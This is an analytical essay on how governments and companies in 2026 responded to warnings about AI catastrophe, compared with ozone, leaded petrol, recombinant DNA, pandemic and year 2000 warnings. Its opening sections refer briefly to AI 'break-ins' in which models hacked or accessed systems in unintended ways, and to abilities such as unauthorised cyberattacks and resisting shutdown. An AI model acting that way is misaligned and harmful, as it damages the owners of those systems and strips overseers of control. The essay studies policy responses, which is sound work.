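| News that senators from both parties were questioning OpenAI, 10 September | 51 | 2 |
| Amodei's call for a slowdown, 12 September | 53 | 4 |
| Trump's "hoax" posts, 14 September | 55 | 6 |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, 23 September | 64 | 15 |
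| White House accord, 29 September | 70 | 21 |
| Super Intelligence Force, 4 October | 75 | 26 |

The responses cluster in the four weeks after Coxon resigned, which suggests that his warning and those that followed had some effect. If the break-in alone had moved officials, we might expect more of them to have acted in late July and August. But there are other explanations. Congress is usually away for most of August, elections were approaching, and legislators wanted something to campaign on. Sanders and Casar probably needed more than 15 days to draft a bill that creates a government department, so they may well have begun before anyone outside Anthropic had heard of Coxon.

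The responses seem to have more to do with the incidents than with the warnings. Mascellino observes that the accord includes a request for companies to ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways, and that this wording follows disclosures by three of the signatories. Sanders and Casar want their new department to remove abilities such as carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and resisting shutdown. The senators also asked OpenAI about the break-in. The accord does not mention human extinction, which Coxon had warned of.

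Amodei's two warnings are useful to compare because they described largely the same danger. In January he wrote a 38-page essay. In September he wrote a much shorter one, which drew support from his two best-known rivals and, within two days, a furious reply from the president. The break-ins happened between the two essays, but so did faster progress in AI, the employees' letter and Coxon's resignation. Amodei had also gone from asking for transparency to asking for a slowdown, which was bigger news. The comparison suggests that incidents make people listen, but the bolder request may have been the reason instead.

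Officials can respond to warnings even when nothing has gone wrong. In 2023, without a comparable break-in, governments held a summit, founded institutes and imposed reporting requirements within eight months of the pause letter. National governments did much less in response to similar warnings in 2025. By then the United States had elected a president who opposed AI regulation, and Britain had a new government that put more weight on growth. Who holds office may therefore matter as much as whether there has been an incident. Between 2025 and 2026, the same American president moved from revoking safety rules to sponsoring a voluntary accord. That change is easier to attribute to the events of 2026, though not to any one of them.

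John Kingdon, another political scientist, argued that policy changes when three things coincide: a problem that people recognise, a proposal that is ready, and a favourable political moment. On this view, warnings and incidents can both contribute to the same change. The break-ins made the problem visible, but the signatories of the 2023 letter had already asked for outside audits, and people had spent three years working out how to do them. Without that work, officials who wanted to respond would have had less to propose.

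Earlier warnings also affected how people understood the break-ins. The break-ins did little damage, and a company that had never heard of misalignment might have treated them as a network security problem. Coxon's warning and the Hugging Face break-in also made each other more newsworthy. WPLG's *Lawmakers pay growing attention to AI risks as Trump largely brushes off* (2026) covered them together and presented the break-in as evidence that companies do not know how to control what they build.

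Researchers could learn more from dated drafts of the bill and the accord, or from officials' messages. If drafting of the accord began in early August, Coxon cannot have prompted it. Researchers could also study how officials respond to a serious incident that nobody has recently warned about, though people now warn about AI so often that such an incident may never occur.

### Which requests people granted

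Sorting the responses by what they demand of developers shows a clearer pattern than sorting them by date.

| Kind of request | After the 2023 warnings | In 2024 and 2025 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study | Safety institutes, international report | Institutes kept under new names | Super Intelligence Force |
| Disclosure | US reporting order, revoked in 2025 | Laws in California, New York and the EU | Steps towards a US–China incident hotline |
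| Testing | Voluntary promises | Required by the EU; audits dropped in California | Voluntary accord; evaluators inside Anthropic |
| Limits on development | No pause; companies promise to set their own limits | No ban; New York's law softened | Short delays by OpenAI and Anthropic; a bill in Congress |

Governments have always granted requests for study, and have granted requests for disclosure fairly often. They have made testing compulsory only in Europe, and have mostly left it to companies elsewhere. No government has passed a law that limits how fast companies may develop AI, although people have asked for one since 2023.

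The American government temporarily banned one of Anthropic's more advanced models, according to ABC News, and Trump has said that his administration stopped the company from doing "bad, or potentially bad" things. This shows that a government hostile to regulation can still restrict a developer quickly when it wants to. But the Pentagon had also tried to label Anthropic a security risk, so the ban may have resulted partly from that dispute, and it is weak evidence that officials were acting on warnings about catastrophe.

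The rows differ in expert support as well as cost. Almost everyone who takes the danger seriously supports more research, but many of them disagree about a pause, as Amodei did in 2023. An official who funded an institute and refused a pause may have been following the balance of expert advice or choosing the cheapest option, and the pattern would be the same either way. The two explanations should be easier to tell apart now that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both favour slowing down. If experts and companies increasingly agree on limits and governments still refuse them, cost becomes the better explanation.

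Counting granted requests also exaggerates how much changed. Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, points out that the six companies had already adopted several of the accord's practices, so on those points they promised to carry on as before. The outside auditor and the board committee are the parts most likely to change something, for any company that had neither. A law that only requires companies to publish plans they had written anyway can also add little. It is useful mostly because it stops them from withdrawing the plans later.

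That protection has some value, because most of the measures that people have undone were easy to undo. Trump revoked Biden's executive order with a signature, and Anthropic dropped its pledge without needing anyone's permission. The laws have lasted better. The EU has delayed part of its Act but not repealed it, and California's law remains in force despite the federal government's efforts against such laws. The White House accord is voluntary, so any of the six companies could abandon it without breaking the law.

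## When warnings about other dangers were heeded

Companies and governments have acted on some warnings about dangers unrelated to AI before anyone could identify a victim, but have taken half a century to act on others. Comparing these cases gives some idea of which obstacles are hardest to overcome.

| Danger | First serious warning | Effective action | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the ozone layer | 1974 | 1987, Montreal Protocol | 13 years |
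| Lead in petrol | 1922 | 1973 in the United States, 2021 worldwide | 51 and 99 years |
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1974, voluntary pause | 1 year |
| Pandemics | 1992 | Partial from 2005, still incomplete in 2020 | At least 28 years |

Some of these dates are debatable. Action counts as effective here once most of the people responsible had changed what they did or agreed to change it.

### Ozone

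In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, would rise into the stratosphere and destroy the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Nobody had yet observed any ozone loss, but Molina and Rowland warned that losing a tenth of the ozone could cause as many as 80,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year in the United States.

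The industry fought back. A trade magazine suggested that the two chemists were Soviet agents, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (Andersen, Sherman and colleagues, 2018). DuPont, a leading manufacturer, complained in an advertisement about a valuable industry being "hypothesized out of existence", quoted in EIA's *The man who helped alert the world to a looming disaster*. Rowland's colleagues shunned him for supporting a ban, and, according to the New Statesman (2012), almost no university chemistry department would invite him to speak for nearly a decade.

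Some sceptics also claimed that chemical companies had invented the theory to sell replacements for CFCs when their patents ran out. People now say much the same about AI companies' warnings. Some companies did profit from the replacements, but the theory was still correct.

Almost all American companies had stopped using CFCs in spray cans by 1978, when regulators banned the non-essential uses. The alternatives were cheaper, and the first companies to switch advertised against those that had not. Makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, who could not switch so easily, denied the science and predicted economic disaster well into the 1980s. Both industries had heard the same warning, so the cost of switching probably explains much of the difference in their responses. But a cheap substitute did not always persuade companies to switch. European manufacturers insisted that there were no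 alternatives to CFC sprays, although the sprays they sold in the United States no longer contained CFCs.

In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen sharply every spring since at least 1981. Two months earlier, 34 countries had agreed to cooperate on research but had set no limits on CFCs. In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Commission signed the Montreal Protocol, which limited CFCs, before scientists had published proof that CFCs caused the Antarctic ozone hole. The signers knew about the hole, and they also had a new expert estimate that replacement chemicals would cost three to five times as much as CFCs, or less than $9 a kilogram. A household refrigerator needs much less than a kilogram.

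The protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which made free riding less attractive. From 1990 a fund helped poorer countries pay for the change. The first limits were weak, but governments tightened them repeatedly, and by 2017 they had phased out 99 per cent of the chemicals covered. Several of Andersen's co-authors on this history had worked for the protocol's institutions, so they may be generous to it, but independent measurements confirm that the chemicals are declining in the atmosphere.

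### Leaded petrol

The European Environment Agency has published two collections of case histories called *Late lessons from early warnings*. In a chapter titled *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, Needleman and Gee describe one of the longest delays in acting on a warning. In 1922, as General Motors prepared to sell a lead additive that made engines run better, the chemist Mansfield Clark warned the US Public Health Service that the additive would be a "serious menace to the public health". Thomas Midgley, the company's chief chemist, replied that General Motors had considered the question seriously but had no experimental data. He was still confident that the average street would have too little lead to detect.

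In October 1924 five workers at one plant died within days, some after hallucinating, and New York banned leaded petrol. The deaths were a focusing event that led the government to hold a one-day conference and the manufacturer to suspend sales. An expert committee then spent seven months studying 252 people who worked with petrol or cars. It found no good grounds for a ban, but it warned that longer exposure might prove harmful and urged the government to keep investigating. The government didn't, and for the next 40 years the companies that profited from the lead additive paid for all the research on it.

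Alcohol could have been used instead of lead. Midgley had promoted it as a fuel in 1921, but after his company invested in lead, he denied that there was any alternative. Alcohol would probably have made the company much less money. A substitute therefore speeds up action only if it suits the companies that would have to adopt it.

In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson published evidence that people had hundreds of times more lead in their bodies than their pre-industrial ancestors. He then lost research contracts with the Public Health Service and the oil industry. General Motors, which had sold its share of the lead business in 1962, finally changed its position. In 1970 it announced that it would fit its cars with catalytic converters, which lead ruins, to meet new pollution rules. Regulators ordered a gradual reduction of lead in petrol in 1973, and the courts upheld the order in 1976.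 By 1980 the average American's blood contained 37 per cent less lead than four years earlier. UNEP's *Era of leaded petrol over* (2021) reports that 117 countries still used leaded petrol in 2002 and that the last, Algeria, stopped in July 2021.

Needleman took part in this dispute. He had shown that lead lowered children's IQ scores, and the industry had attacked his character. His account is hard on the companies, but the dates and the missing research are well documented.

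The history of asbestos shows that passing a rule may not be enough. The British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported in 1898 that the dust was injuring workers. By 1918 American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover people who worked with it, so insurers can recognise a danger early without making anyone remove it. Britain regulated the dust in 1931, but Gee and Greenberg's *Asbestos* reports only two prosecutions in the next 37 years. Britain did not decide to ban white asbestos until 1998, according to the European Environment Agency's *Introduction* to the first collection.

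### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different organisms. Some feared they might accidentally turn harmless bacteria into ones that caused cancer or resisted antibiotics. On 26 July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking colleagues everywhere to stop certain experiments until they could assess the danger. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed the pause.

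About 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California the following February, along with lawyers, officials and journalists. They had little data, and some prominent participants objected to any restrictions, but the group decided that research should resume under strict guidelines. The US National Institutes of Health, which funded much of the work, issued its own guidelines in 1976.

The harm that scientists feared from recombinant DNA never appeared. Berg (2004), in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA*, writes that scientists had since done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented hazard to public health. He still considers the episode a success because scientists earned the public's trust by raising the problem themselves. Berg organised the meeting, so he has a reason to judge it favourably. But the pause lasted only about seven months and covered only some experiments,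 which was a small sacrifice for checking whether they were safe.

The pause on some recombinant DNA experiments that began in 1974 lasted slightly longer than the six-month pause the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies for in 2023, which no company agreed to. The scientists of 1974 had careers and reputations at stake, but few had investors. Genentech, the first large company built on the technology, was founded in 1976. Berg doubted that the same approach would work on controversies where people have strong economic interests or where opposing sides have already hardened their positions.

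### Pandemics

In 1992 the US Institute of Medicine warned that new infectious diseases were a growing threat and that the country was poorly prepared. Many similar warnings followed. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, an independent group convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned of a "very real threat" of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people. COVID-19 appeared about three months later. The World Health Organization estimates that the pandemic directly or indirectly caused almost 15 million deaths in its first two years.

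Governments had partly heeded these warnings. When bird flu spread in 2005, President George W. Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and Congress provided about $6 billion within a year. But the effort faded, and after the government handed out about 85 million protective masks from its stockpile during the 2009 flu pandemic, it largely failed to replace them. Its main grants for state and local preparedness fell from about $940 million in 2002 to $675 million in 2020, even before adjusting for inflation.

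Preparing for a pandemic would have been cheap. In 2016 a commission organised by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that it would take an extra $4.5 billion a year worldwide, about 60 cents a person, and that pandemics caused an average loss of $60 billion a year. No rich industry opposed buying masks, and a country that prepared did not fall behind its rivals. Officials mostly heard and believed the warnings, so the failure came at the third step, ranking. They spent money on preparation after each scare and then moved on to other problems.

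South Korea did better, and its government seems to have learned more from a small outbreak at home than from years of reports about a larger one. In 2015, MERS, another coronavirus, killed 38 people there, and the government changed the law so that it could approve new tests quickly in an emergency. It approved its first COVID-19 test in early February 2020, when the United States was struggling with a faulty one.

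### How AI compares

| | Ozone | Leaded petrol | Recombinant DNA | Pandemics | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who had to act | About 20 CFC makers and their customers | A few US companies at first | Scientists in a small new field | Nearly every government | A few frontier developers, mostly in two countries |
| Cost of acting | Moderate, and low for sprays | High for the makers of the additive | Some months of delay | A few billion dollars a year | Very high for developers |
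| Substitute | Yes, and cheaper for sprays | Yes, but less profitable | Other experiments | None needed | For some uses only |
| Visible harm | A hole, but no identifiable victims | Dead workers, then hidden damage | None | Several smaller outbreaks | Break-ins that did little damage |
| Scientific agreement | Weak in 1974, strong by the late 1980s | Divided, with industry controlling research | Divided | Strong, except about timing | Divided |
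| Checking compliance | Feasible | Easy, by testing petrol | Difficult | Partly feasible | Partly feasible |

AI looks most like the ozone case in the first row, because only a few companies can train frontier models, though that could change as training gets cheaper. But acting on the warnings would cost these companies much more. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue, and the company could sell the same customers a replacement. A frontier developer that stopped improving its models would give up most of what its investors are paying for.

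AI systems built for a single task, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, can replace general-purpose models for some uses and are probably easier to control. But many customers want one system that can do almost anything, and that generality is also a large part of what worries people who warn about AI risk.

Like the ozone hole, the 2026 break-ins revealed a problem before it had hurt many people. But scientists could measure the hole again every spring and estimate how much skin cancer a given loss of ozone would cause. Nobody can calculate from a break-in how likely AI is to escape human control, which helps explain why AI researchers still disagree. Few scientists publicly supported Molina and Rowland at first, but later measurements settled the argument.

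Inspectors could count AI chips, but not ideas for better algorithms. CFCs are easier to police because they leave a lasting trace in the air, which a secret training run does not. In 2018 scientists noticed that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and they later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell again soon afterwards.

These cases count against some simple explanations of why people ignore warnings. Ozone loss was invisible and gradual, and most of the cancers would have come decades later, yet American companies and their customers gave up CFC sprays within four years. So people can act on a danger that feels remote, at least when acting is cheap. Governments neglected pandemic preparedness even though it was also cheap and had no powerful opponents, so reducing the AI industry's influence would not guarantee that governments act on warnings about AI.

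Four cases are too few to show which of the six factors in the table matters most, and other cases might suggest a different answer. The European Environment Agency drew on more cases, though in most of them action came late. It concluded that a lack of political will, when costs and benefits conflicted, seemed to matter even more than a lack of trusted information, as quoted in its *Science for precautionary decision-making*.

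### Studies of ignored warnings

In *Warnings* (2017), the former US counterterrorism chief Richard Clarke and his colleague R. P. Eddy look for what neglected warnings have in common. They call the people who gave these warnings Cassandras, after the princess in Greek myth whose true prophecies nobody believed. From cases including Hurricane Katrina and the Fukushima nuclear accident, they derive a "Cassandra coefficient", a list of 24 factors about the warning, the person giving it, the officials who hear it and the critics who reject it. Three of these factors are that the event has never happened before, that no single official is responsible for it, and that too many other problems compete for attention (NDU Press, 2017).

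All three fit AI catastrophe well. According to MIT News, Clarke adds that real Cassandras show their data to other experts and ask to be proved wrong, and that nobody can prove them wrong. This is a good test for a claim about a weak levee or a fraudulent fund, but it is less useful for a prediction about machines that do not exist yet, because critics may be unable to disprove the prediction even if it is false.

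The business scholars Max Bazerman and Michael Watkins study "predictable surprises". MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* describes these as problems that some people know about, that are getting worse and that will probably become a crisis, but that leaders have not made a priority or have responded to too slowly. Preventing them usually requires spending now for a later benefit. West, in *Best In Brief*, describes their remedy as having leaders recognise a threat, give it priority and mobilise people against it. These three tasks correspond roughly to the four steps, with recognition covering both hearing and believing. AI meets most of the definition, but people disagree about whether it will probably cause a crisis.

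Both books have a serious weakness as guides to which warnings deserve attention. They choose their past cases from disasters that happened, which leaves out experts whom officials ignored and who turned out to be wrong. Shelf Awareness's review of *Warnings* (2017) describes Clarke and Eddy's seven case studies as featuring "accurate visions of looming disasters".

Suppose officials neglect 1,000 warnings and 20 of them come true. The event had never happened before in 15 of those 20 cases, and in 490 of the 980 false warnings. A researcher who studied only the 20 disasters would find this feature in 75 per cent of them and might think it a useful sign that a warning will come true. But only 15 of the 505 warnings with the feature come true, or 3 per cent, which is barely more than the 2 per cent for all neglected warnings.

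The blog Bayesian Investor (2018) describes an informal attempt to apply Clarke and Eddy's criteria to other warnings, including those about al-Qaeda's plans in the late 1990s, a shortage of internet addresses and the dangers of "dihydrogen monoxide", a joke name for water. The blogger kept arriving at "a firm 'maybe'". The criteria will not settle the argument about AI if they cannot clearly separate a real threat such as al-Qaeda from a made-up one.

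Clarke and Eddy also examined warnings about the future, which is a fairer test. According to Mal Warwick on Books, these included a killer pandemic, a meteor strike, a sudden rise in sea level and runaway AI. The pandemic came within three years, but so many experts were predicting one that Clarke and Eddy hardly needed a special method to choose it, and the other warnings have no deadlines.

### Counting false alarms

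Hansen and Tickner wrote *The precautionary principle and false alarms* for the European Environment Agency's second collection to find out how often precautions prove unnecessary. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation of health or environmental risks. They judged that 28 of the risks were real, including the loss of the ozone layer, and that the evidence on 32 was still unsettled. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had acted and that scientists were later highly confident the suspected risk did not exist.

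Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is no reason to avoid precautions, but their figure of four out of 88 doesn't measure how often warnings are wrong. They excluded 11 alarms because no regulator had acted on them. One was the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism, which health agencies rightly rejected. An estimate of how often neglected warnings are right would have to include such cases. Some of the 32 unsettled risks may also turn out to be harmless. Hansen and Tickner acknowledge that other researchers might classify the cases differently.

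The American government heeded a warning of a flu pandemic in 1976 that proved to be a false alarm. Early that year, a new strain of swine flu infected 12 soldiers at an army base, and one died. The strain resembled the 1918 flu, which had killed tens of millions of people, so President Gerald Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but the flu never came back. Officials stopped the programme because reports linked the vaccine to a rare nerve disease. By then they knew of 107 cases, some of them in unvaccinated people, and six people had died.

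Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong, given what scientists knew at the time. But one adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of a pandemic. Other officials thought distributing it would then take too long, and his committee never properly discussed the idea. The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 letter made a similar request, for the means to slow down without a decision to do so. The same objection applies, since a slowdown that takes months to arrange could come too late.

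### The year 2000 problem

People sometimes disagree, even afterwards, about whether a warning was right. Many old computer programs stored only the last two digits of the year, so they might have treated 2000 as 1900. Programmers had raised the problem by the 1970s, and it became widely known in the 1990s. Organisations around the world spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000.

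The economist John Quiggin argued that much of this money was wasted, because countries such as Italy, and many small businesses, had done far less and had few problems. Martyn Thomas, who led work on the problem at the consulting firm Deloitte, replied that engineers had found and fixed many serious faults. Countries that started late may also have benefited from software that companies elsewhere had already repaired. Some of the remaining faults caused harm. A hospital computer in Sheffield miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and more than 150 of them received wrong results from tests for Down's syndrome.

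Both men could be right, if repairs to banks and power stations were necessary while many checks on less important equipment were not. The warning was also much easier to test than one about AI, because it had a fixed date and engineers could set a computer's clock forward to see what happened.

If precautions against AI catastrophe work, people will probably argue about whether they were needed, as they have about the repairs for the year 2000 problem. The repair records from the 1990s are the best evidence that the year 2000 problem was real. AI developers could make the argument about their precautions easier to settle by recording the dangerous behaviour they find in tests, and what they do about it, before they release a model.
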